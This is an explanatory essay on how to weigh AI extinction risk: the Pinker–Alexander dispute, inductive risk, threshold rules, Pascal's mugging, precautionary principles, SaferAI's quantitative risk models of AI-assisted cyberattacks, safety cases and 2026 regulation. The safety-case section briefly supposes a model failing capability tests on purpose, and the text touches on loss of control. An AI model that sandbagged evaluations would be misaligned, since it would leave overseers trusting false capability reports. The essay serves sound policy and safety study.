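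However, Johnston searched only for accounts pushing one side's message. Any story that reached 173 million views would probably have produced a burst of angry posts without coordination. He acknowledges that some of the busiest critics had no known ties to the industry, and that well-funded groups also promote the warnings. Because both sides have money behind them, Goldman's test of interests gives no reason to trust one over the other. The test is more useful for judging individuals, since someone who gives up a fortune to warn or reassure the public is at least unlikely to be lying.

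### The challenge to a debate

Scott Alexander was annoyed by Steven Pinker's posts about people who fear AI, and on 20 September 2026 he challenged Pinker to a public debate with money on the result. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He called staged debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", because they reduce a complicated question to two sides, reward clever put-downs, and have results that depend on who buys a ticket. He said that in his only such debate, his opponent Malcolm Gladwell began by calling his hair effeminate. He also objected to betting on an audience vote when he and Alexander could bet on predictions that could be checked against events.

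Alexander agreed that live debates are a bad way to find the truth, but said that finding it hadn't been his purpose. He thought Pinker's public statements about AI were dishonourable, and he wanted to read them aloud on a stage and ask "Really?" after each sentence.

An earlier debate on the same question supports Pinker's view of audience votes, since it would be hard to learn anything about AI from the result. In 2023 the Munk Debates in Toronto put Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark against LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell on whether AI research poses an existential threat. About two-thirds of the audience said yes beforehand, and nearly as many said yes afterwards. The side that gains votes wins, so LeCun and Mitchell won because a few percent of the audience had changed their minds.

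But the format isn't the only obstacle, since the persuasion tournament had none of these faults and its participants still didn't agree. Alexander's wish to confront Pinker with his own words also has some merit. Lawyers cross-examine witnesses because questions are harder to avoid in person than on paper. Pinker and Alexander could have questioned each other this way without an audience or a vote. They exchanged long letters instead, which at least let each look up what the other had written.

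### Do failed predictions discredit a critic?

Alexander reviewed Pinker's record in his letter. In 2019, when OpenAI's best language model was GPT-2, Pinker already doubted that AI would become much more intelligent. In 2022, the best models still failed at questions such as how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and adds another. Alexander predicted that larger models would get these right, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. In 2023, Pinker noted that chatbots couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and evening was also alive in the afternoon, and wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". GPT-4 could soon answer the trophy question, and an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

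Pinker's failed predictions about AI are relevant to part of his case. He says that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a single quantity that can increase without limit, whereas he sees any intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others. He had the same doubts when he underestimated each new generation of models, so readers have reason to trust his judgement less on how capable AI will become. He also argues that a system can be intelligent without wanting to dominate anyone, because those traits go together in humans only through evolution. His poor record of predicting what models can do is little evidence against this argument. People who can follow it should judge it directly, and need his record only for the parts they have to take on trust.

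Pinker replied in November by applying the test to Alexander, who had helped to write AI 2027. The year that AI 2027 had named as most likely for the technology to arrive was then about six weeks away. Pinker also mocked Alexander's estimate that AI has between a one in five and a one in three chance of wiping out humanity. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) quotes Pinker's description of such figures as "moods with decimal points".

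If no superhuman coder arrives by the end of 2027, that will be weak evidence against the forecast by Alexander and his co-authors. After correcting their model, they put the chance of one by then at about 30 per cent, which leaves about a 70 per cent chance of none. A sceptic who put the chance of one at 5 per cent would have given a 95 per cent chance of none. The result would therefore raise the odds of the sceptic's view relative to theirs by a factor of 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4. Alexander's 20 per cent estimate for extinction would be harder still to test, since its deadline is 2100.

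In an essay adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker wrote that a probability for a very rare event is "essentially a readout of the assessor's subjective confidence". He blamed inflated figures partly on a public that takes gloomy commentators more seriously than calm ones. His main example was the Y2K bug, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began. Companies and governments spent about $100 billion on repairs, and some programmers took the lack of major failures as proof that the repairs had worked. Pinker replied that many countries and small businesses that had done nothing had no trouble either. That comparison is better evidence than most false alarms provide, although countries that did nothing may also have had fewer old computers.

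Y2K shows that technical experts can frighten one another over very little, and Pinker was right about it at the time. But he applies the lesson only to predictions of disaster, not to his own doubts about them. In the same essay, he warned against mixing real threats with "exotic scenarios with minuscule or unknown probabilities". Calling a probability "minuscule" also expresses someone's personal confidence, and he can't know that the probabilities are small if they are unknown.

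## How strong the evidence must be before acting

Two people can agree on every fact about a technology, and even on the probability of disaster, and still disagree about what to do. They may differ, for example, on how bad it would be to stop a harmless technology. This is part of the disagreement between Tyler Cowen and the people who fear AI. Cowen wants a model before governments restrict an industry, because he expects mistaken restrictions to reduce freedom and growth. His opponents want proof of safety before companies build a superintelligence, because they think people could lose everything if the companies are wrong. Each side demands more evidence for the claim that it thinks would do more harm if accepted by mistake.

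### Inductive risk

Inductive risk is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Richard Rudner gave the best-known argument about it in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A chemist needs much stronger evidence to accept that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than a factory inspector needs to accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner concluded that scientists have to make ethical judgements as part of doing science.

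The Manhattan Project's scientists considered whether the first atomic bomb could start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been above about three in a million. With some 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that limit allowed an expected loss of nearly 7,000 lives. Buck published his account in 1959, but the physicists' 1946 report on the danger contains no such limit, so Compton may have made the decision sound more precise than it was.

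Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept them, and leave the decision to whoever has to act. His example was a batch of polio vaccine, which was topical because in 1955 an American company had released vaccine containing live virus, paralysing well over a hundred people. The evidence that a batch is free of live virus might be good enough for vaccinating pet monkeys but not children. The hypothesis is the same in both cases, so whether the evidence is strong enough to accept it depends on how the vaccine will be used.

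Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 5 per cent, he said, has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5 per cent. Scientists also decide which claims to accept before they reach a number. The philosopher Heather Douglas described how pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats that had eaten dioxin, and counted different numbers of tumours. The more borderline slides a pathologist calls cancerous, the more dangerous dioxin looks. *Inductive Risk*, an article on the debate, quotes her view that scientists should weigh "the potential social and ethical consequences of error" in such cases.

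Jeffrey's division of labour is still worth keeping as far as possible. People who raise their probability of extinction because extinction would be so terrible, and then multiply it by the size of the loss, have counted the loss twice. Nobody who hears only the final number can correct for this. The ignition report also leaned towards caution, but it stated its pessimistic assumptions, so readers could allow for them.

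### A threshold for action

Suppose a disaster has probability p and would cause a loss L. A measure against it costs C and removes a fraction r of the risk. Without the measure, the expected loss is pL. With it, people pay C and still face an expected loss of (1 − r)pL. The measure is worth taking if

C + (1 − r)pL < pL,

which simplifies to p > C/(rL). The threshold is therefore

p* = C / (rL).

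If the measure costs £1 billion, removes a tenth of the risk, and the disaster would cost £1,000 billion, then p* = 1 / (0.1 × 1,000), or 1 per cent.

People can use this rule without an exact value of p. Suppose experts can only narrow p to between 2 and 20 per cent. The table applies that range to four invented measures against the same £1,000 billion loss.

| Cost of the measure | Share of the risk it removes | Threshold p* | Decision if p is between 2% and 20% |
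|---|---|---|---|
| £1 billion | 10% | 1% | Take it |
| £10 billion | 10% | 10% | Unclear |
| £50 billion | 10% | 50% | Don't take it |
| £10 billion | 90% | 1.1% | Take it |

The cheapest measure is worthwhile even at the bottom of the range. For the second, the threshold falls inside the range, so the decision depends on which experts are right. The last row has the same cost as the second but a clear answer, because the measure works better. Finding a more effective measure can therefore be as useful as finding out more about the danger. (The economist Charles Jones's spending model uses similar reasoning to work out how much to spend.)

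For the same reason, forecasters who disagree about the danger may still agree about a measure. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median forecast was 0.38 per cent among superforecasters and 3 per cent among AI experts. Both forecasts would justify a measure with a threshold of 0.1 per cent, but only the experts' would justify one with a threshold of 1 per cent.

People argue a great deal about p, but r deserves as much scrutiny. A rule meant to make AI safer could drive research towards less careful companies and increase the danger, which would make r negative. If the £1 billion measure has a 70 per cent chance of cutting the risk by a tenth and a 30 per cent chance of raising it by a tenth, it removes only 4 per cent of the risk on average, and the threshold for p rises from 1 per cent to 2.5 per cent.

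### Pascal's mugging

When L is enormous, p* is tiny, and following the rule leads to absurd decisions. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. A stranger asks for £5 and says that otherwise he will use magic powers to kill a trillion trillion people. He is almost certainly lying. But if each life is worth £1 million and paying him would remove the danger, p* is 5 × 10⁻³⁰, and it is hard to be confident that the chance he is telling the truth is lower than that. The rule therefore seems to require paying him, and paying any later stranger who threatens to kill even more people.

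The same reasoning is sensible with smaller numbers. Jeffrey finds it in Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates defends looking for knowledge even though there may be none to find. If knowledge is worth 1,000 times the effort of looking for it, the search is worthwhile when the chance of finding it is at least one in a thousand. Jeffrey points out that Pascal's wager, the argument for betting on God's existence because heaven is worth so much, has the same structure.

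Philosophers and economists have proposed several ways to refuse the mugger. One is to argue that he might be just as likely to kill those people if someone does pay, so the two possibilities cancel. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that the probability assigned to the mugger's claim should shrink as the number of victims grows, because very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of so many others. If doubling the number of victims halves the probability, he gains nothing by naming a larger number. A simpler policy is to ignore every probability below some limit, but the ignored risks can add up. A company that ignored all risks below one in a million could run a million experiments, each with a one in two million chance of disaster, and have a 39 per cent chance of causing at least one disaster.

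Critics say that people who worry about extinction from AI have fallen for Pascal's mugging, in which a large enough possible loss justifies action however improbable it is. Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, answers that a mugging needs a minute probability, while the median AI researcher in a survey published in late 2023 gave a 5 per cent chance of harm on the scale of extinction. He adds that nobody has to treat the loss as infinite, since AI could do unacceptable harm short of extinction. Such percentages are unreliable, as critics of p(doom) point out, but even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent is far higher than the probabilities in a Pascal's mugging.

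The criticism is fairer when an argument works only if we count trillions of people who might live in the distant future. A quick check is to recalculate the threshold with only the people alive today and see whether the measure still looks worthwhile. The evidence for the probability also matters. The chance that one vote decides a national election may be about one in ten million, but people can estimate it from polls and past results, whereas the only evidence for the mugger's claim is his word.

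### Precautionary principles

Governments and campaigners have adopted precautionary principles for cases where nobody can estimate p well. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak version, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This version is hard to dispute, and anyone who uses the threshold rule already accepts it, because p* is usually far below certainty. It still rules out the safe uncertainty fallacy, the inference that things will be fine because nobody knows how they will go.

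Stronger versions of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever wants to do something new. In 1998 a group of scientists, lawyers and activists adopted one at a conference at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. Taken literally, it means that nobody may release a plastic-eating bacterium until they have shown that it is safe, however much good it might do.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids everything, including precautions, because they have risks of their own. Banning a bacterium that eats plastic, for example, would leave the plastic in the sea. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany closed eight of its 17 nuclear reactors within months and later phased out the rest. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the phase-out caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year,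 mostly from air pollution as power stations burned more coal. A rule against taking any unproven risk would have forbidden both running the reactors and closing them. Sunstein thinks people find the principle helpful only because they look at one danger and overlook the others.

This is a good objection to a rule that ignores the downsides of precaution, but not to precaution itself. The threshold rule can address it by including the extra deaths from coal in C. Sunstein himself accepts a narrower precautionary principle. When nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe, he thinks it can make sense to choose the policy with the least bad worst outcome, if it doesn't cost too much.

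Minimax is statisticians' name for the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome. Jeffrey calls it "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism". He cites the statistician Abraham Wald's proof that, under fairly mild conditions, someone who follows minimax makes the same choice as someone who assigns the least favourable probabilities. So people who use minimax because they distrust probabilities act as if they believed very pessimistic ones. Minimax also gives little help when both options have a terrible worst case. AI might kill everyone, but a country that gives up AI might lose a war to a tyranny that doesn't, or suffer a pandemic that AI could have stopped.

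### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes at the research organisation RAND developed robust decision making for problems where experts can't agree on the right model or probabilities. Analysts start with the possible policies and test each one in a large number of simulated futures. They look for the conditions in which a policy fails, change the policy to deal with them, and test it again. People consider probabilities only at the end, when they have to judge whether the remaining failures are likely enough to worry about.

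A small invented example for AI shows how this works. The numbers are the net benefits of three policies in three possible futures.

| Policy | AI is safe | AI is dangerous, with clear warnings | AI is dangerous, without warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 100 | −300 | −300 |
| Monitoring, with power to halt development | 90 | 60 | −250 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Monitoring does well in the first two futures and fails in the third, so the most useful thing to investigate is whether dangerous AI would show warning signs in time. If the first two futures are equally likely, monitoring does better on average than a ban as long as the chance of danger without warning is below about 23 per cent. The choice still requires a value judgement, because someone who cares most about the worst outcome will choose the ban, while someone who wants good results in most futures will choose monitoring.

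RAND's analysts used the method with a water agency east of Los Angeles. They found that its long-term plan would become very expensive mainly if the climate grew drier, less rain soaked into the ground, and supplies from elsewhere fell, all at the same time. The agency could then start saving water and capturing storm runoff straight away, and watch for signs that it would need to do more. The analysts could build their simulated futures from hydrologists' tested models of rainfall and groundwater. For AI, the futures come from argument and imagination, and analysts can't test a plan against a future that nobody thought of.

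### The case for precaution with AI, and a case against

Bengio argues that nobody knows how to make a smarter-than-human AI behave as its developers intend. He thinks the basic argument for danger is plausible and the stakes are very high, so society should have "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about". In his view, the reassuring arguments fall well short of that standard, and many are only the intuitions of people who feel sure there is no danger. Timing also concerns him, because he and most other AI researchers had expected systems as capable as ChatGPT to take decades longer. They could be wrong again about the next step, and laws and treaties take years to prepare. He would accept a somewhat later cure for cancer in return for more work on safety.

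He agrees with critics that nobody has a quantitative model of future AI that includes scientific progress and politics. Researchers can simulate future climates, but for AI they have only subjective probabilities. He trusts these about as little as economists' long-term predictions, given how few recessions economists have predicted. He thinks the probabilities are a useful signal, but that policy should also draw on arguments that can't be fully quantified. He thinks governments should invest in understanding and reducing the danger if a superintelligence is plausible and could acquire dangerous goals in several ways, including from a person who gives it some on purpose.

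An obvious objection to delaying advanced AI is that people could die waiting for its benefits. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would lead to medicine that prevented a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would result in six million preventable deaths. With 8.2 billion people alive, a year's delay would have to reduce the chance of extinction by at least 0.07 percentage points to prevent more deaths than it caused, on average. A reduction of that size is easy to accept for anyone who puts the danger at 10 per cent and thinks a year would help, but it is impossible if the danger is only 0.05 per cent to begin with. If a delay doesn't reduce the danger at all, it would cause more deaths than it prevented, however great the danger is.

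Opponents of restrictions also doubt that r is positive. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that limiting powerful AI to a few approved companies would concentrate power and make society more fragile, because so much would depend on those companies. They would rather make society resilient, for instance by improving defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. Such defences would be useful even if AI never becomes extremely dangerous.

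Cowen suggests that people may need to see more of AI before they can make it safer, which also affects the calculation. Suppose the danger has a 3 per cent chance of being real and would cost £1,000 billion, and a £10 billion measure would halve that cost. The expected cost is £30 billion if people do nothing and £25 billion if they take the measure now. But if £1 billion of research could show within a year whether the danger was real, they could wait for the result and pay for the measure only if needed. The expected cost would then fall to about £16 billion.

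This works only if the disaster doesn't happen during the year and the measure is still possible afterward, and Bengio doubts that we can count on either. The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether warnings will come in time, which also decided the choice between monitoring and a ban. They have less reason to disagree about cheap measures. Bengio's argument is convincing as a case for research, monitoring and preparing laws, which need relatively little evidence to justify them, but less convincing as a case for a long pause, because he says little about how much a pause would cost or how much of the risk it would remove.

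### From a scenario to a number

To apply the threshold rule, people need values for p, r and L. Researchers led by SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, published a way to estimate such quantities in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, explain the method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to criminals and governments that use AI to attack computer systems. The method has six steps:

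1. List the possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack, and choose a representative few. The team modelled nine.
2. Break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the steps of an attack, and the damage if it succeeds.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who don't use AI, from incident reports and other records.
4. Choose tests that measure how good an AI system is at the relevant skills. The team used Cybench and BountyBench, two collections of hacking tasks.
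5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if the attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty.
6. Draw values from the experts' ranges many times at random and combine them, which gives a spread of estimates for the yearly damage.

For each draw, the expected yearly damage is N × A × P × D, where N is the number of attackers, A the number of attempts each one makes, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D the damage from each success. P is a product of conditional probabilities, one for each step, as in Carlsmith's argument.

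In one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware gang of about ten people with around $1 million attacks a company with 75 to 250 employees. The gang breaks in through a flaw in a public web application, copies and encrypts the company's files, and demands about $100,000. The table shows the arithmetic with invented figures.

| Quantity | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 100 | 120 | × 1.2 |
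| Attempts per gang per year | 50 | 60 | × 1.2 |
| Chance of success | 9% | 14.4% | × 1.6 |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $550,000 | × 1.1 |
| Expected damage per year | $225 million | $570 million | × 2.5 |

No single quantity rises by more than 60 per cent, but damage rises to two and a half times its former level. Someone who tested only whether AI made individual attacks more successful would expect damage of $360 million and miss about 60 per cent of the increase. A defender can also use the model to estimate r. If a new filter halved the chance of breaking in through the web application and the other quantities stayed the same, expected damage would also halve.

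### What the experts contributed

No data connect scores on a hacking test to the number of successful crimes, so that part of the model comes entirely from expert elicitation. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For the ransomware scenario, each expert made 50 best guesses, estimating ten quantities at five levels of AI ability. For each guess, they also gave the lowest and highest plausible values and said how confident they were that the true value lay between them. They then discussed their answers in a workshop led by superforecasters and made all the estimates again. One expert gave a figure that was only a third of the value for attackers without AI, apparently having overlooked that value.

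Human experts were too scarce for the other eight scenarios, so the team used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and told it to play five different cybersecurity specialists. On the ransomware scenario, its probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. These differences multiply, and the humans' estimates of the total increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times the AI's. Since nobody knows the true figure, the comparison can't show which was closer.

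In the models, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two, ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by the most capable states. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But their ranges for attackers with AI were also narrower and more symmetrical than their ranges for attackers without it, which removed the small chance of very large losses and so lowered the average. Part of the apparent reduction therefore comes from the method, much like the drop in the median when the builders of the Analytica model widened their ranges.

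Murray and colleagues also tested whether an expert reviewer would notice bad inputs. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities they gave him, along with the reasons for those three, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, in a field with plenty of past incidents.

They are frank about the limits of the method, and they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. These limits matter most:

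- The experts' ranges are for average damage, so the models probably understate the risk from rare and enormous losses.
- The models treat the number of attackers and their chance of success as independent, although easier attacks would presumably attract more criminals.
- They leave out improvements in defence and the safeguards that AI companies build into their products.
- An entirely new kind of attack has no past record to start from.
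- The nine scenarios don't add up to a figure for the total risk.

The ransomware models come closer to what Cowen asked for than most models built since his challenge, because observation could contradict them. One predicts a large rise in attacks per gang once AI can solve every BountyBench task, and security companies should be able to see such a rise in their data. It would still be hard to show that AI caused the rise, since attackers, defenders and AI systems are all changing at once.

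Murray and colleagues think the method could also cover biological weapons and loss of control over AI. But they acknowledge that loss of control has no baseline without AI, so there is little to base the third step on. An estimate for an AI takeover would then depend almost wholly on the experts' judgement, as Carlsmith's estimate depends on his own. The method therefore works best for familiar crimes that AI makes worse, which are not the main subject of the dispute over extinction.

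### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a main claim, for example that an AI model can't help an amateur carry out a ransomware attack. It breaks this into smaller claims, such as that the model can't find flaws in web applications, and supports each one with evidence, such as the model's failures in tests. It also lists what could invalidate the argument. For example, the model might have failed the tests on purpose, or somebody might later give it better tools.

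*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares risk modelling with safety cases. Risk modellers try to map the important routes to harm and estimate how likely and how bad each one is. People who write safety cases look for the smallest body of evidence that would justify calling the system safe. They often replace a claim they can't test with a related one they can, which helps the argument but may leave a real route to disaster unexamined. Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, think that risk models should supply evidence for safety cases and that neither can replace the other.

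The safety engineer Nancy Leveson thinks that people who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to notice the evidence that it is. This can be seen in the case of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The engineers who wrote the Nimrod's safety case had missed the danger. An official inquiry found that, because the aircraft had flown for decades, they had assumed from the start that it was safe. Leveson suggests that people who write safety cases should instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

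Adding probabilities to a safety case also shows how small doubts accumulate. If an argument needs ten independent claims and each is 95 per cent certain, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60 per cent. A company could make its case look stronger by leaving out the probabilities, without reducing the doubt.

Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied combine estimates of probability with fixed requirements. For example, an airliner must be able to climb safely if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, goes further and refuses to certify a submarine on the basis of probabilities, because nobody can verify them. Its inspectors want measurements and test results, such as proof that the right material went into a pipe.

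Touzet and colleagues want something similar for AI, and argue that the probability of the very worst harms must be zero. This is a stricter standard than the other industries meet, since the engine test shows only that an aircraft can survive one particular failure, not that it can never crash. They also admit that nobody can currently give such guarantees for AI. Engineers know what each part of a reactor is for, while AI developers train a model on data and then try to find out what it can do. Touzet and colleagues therefore recommend research into AI systems that could be proved safe.

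### What regulators and AI companies require in 2026

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. As Touzet and colleagues note, signatories agree to model these risks. They must also say in advance what level of risk they would find unacceptable. However, they can define that level by what a model can do, and estimates of probability and harm are optional.

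A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The developers choose their own methods and thresholds.

AI companies' rules also tend to start from capabilities. If tests show that a model can, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon, the company must add certain safeguards before releasing it. Murray and colleagues object that this approach doesn't show how much risk the safeguards remove. By late 2025, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had included safety cases in their policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 provided for internal review of reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards.

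Neither the European code nor the Californian law sets a maximum probability of disaster. American aviation rules do, requiring that failures that would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. Manufacturers can support a claim to meet this limit by testing components and counting faults over millions of flights. If a regulator set a similar limit for losing control of an AI system, companies would currently have little besides experts' estimates to show that they met it.
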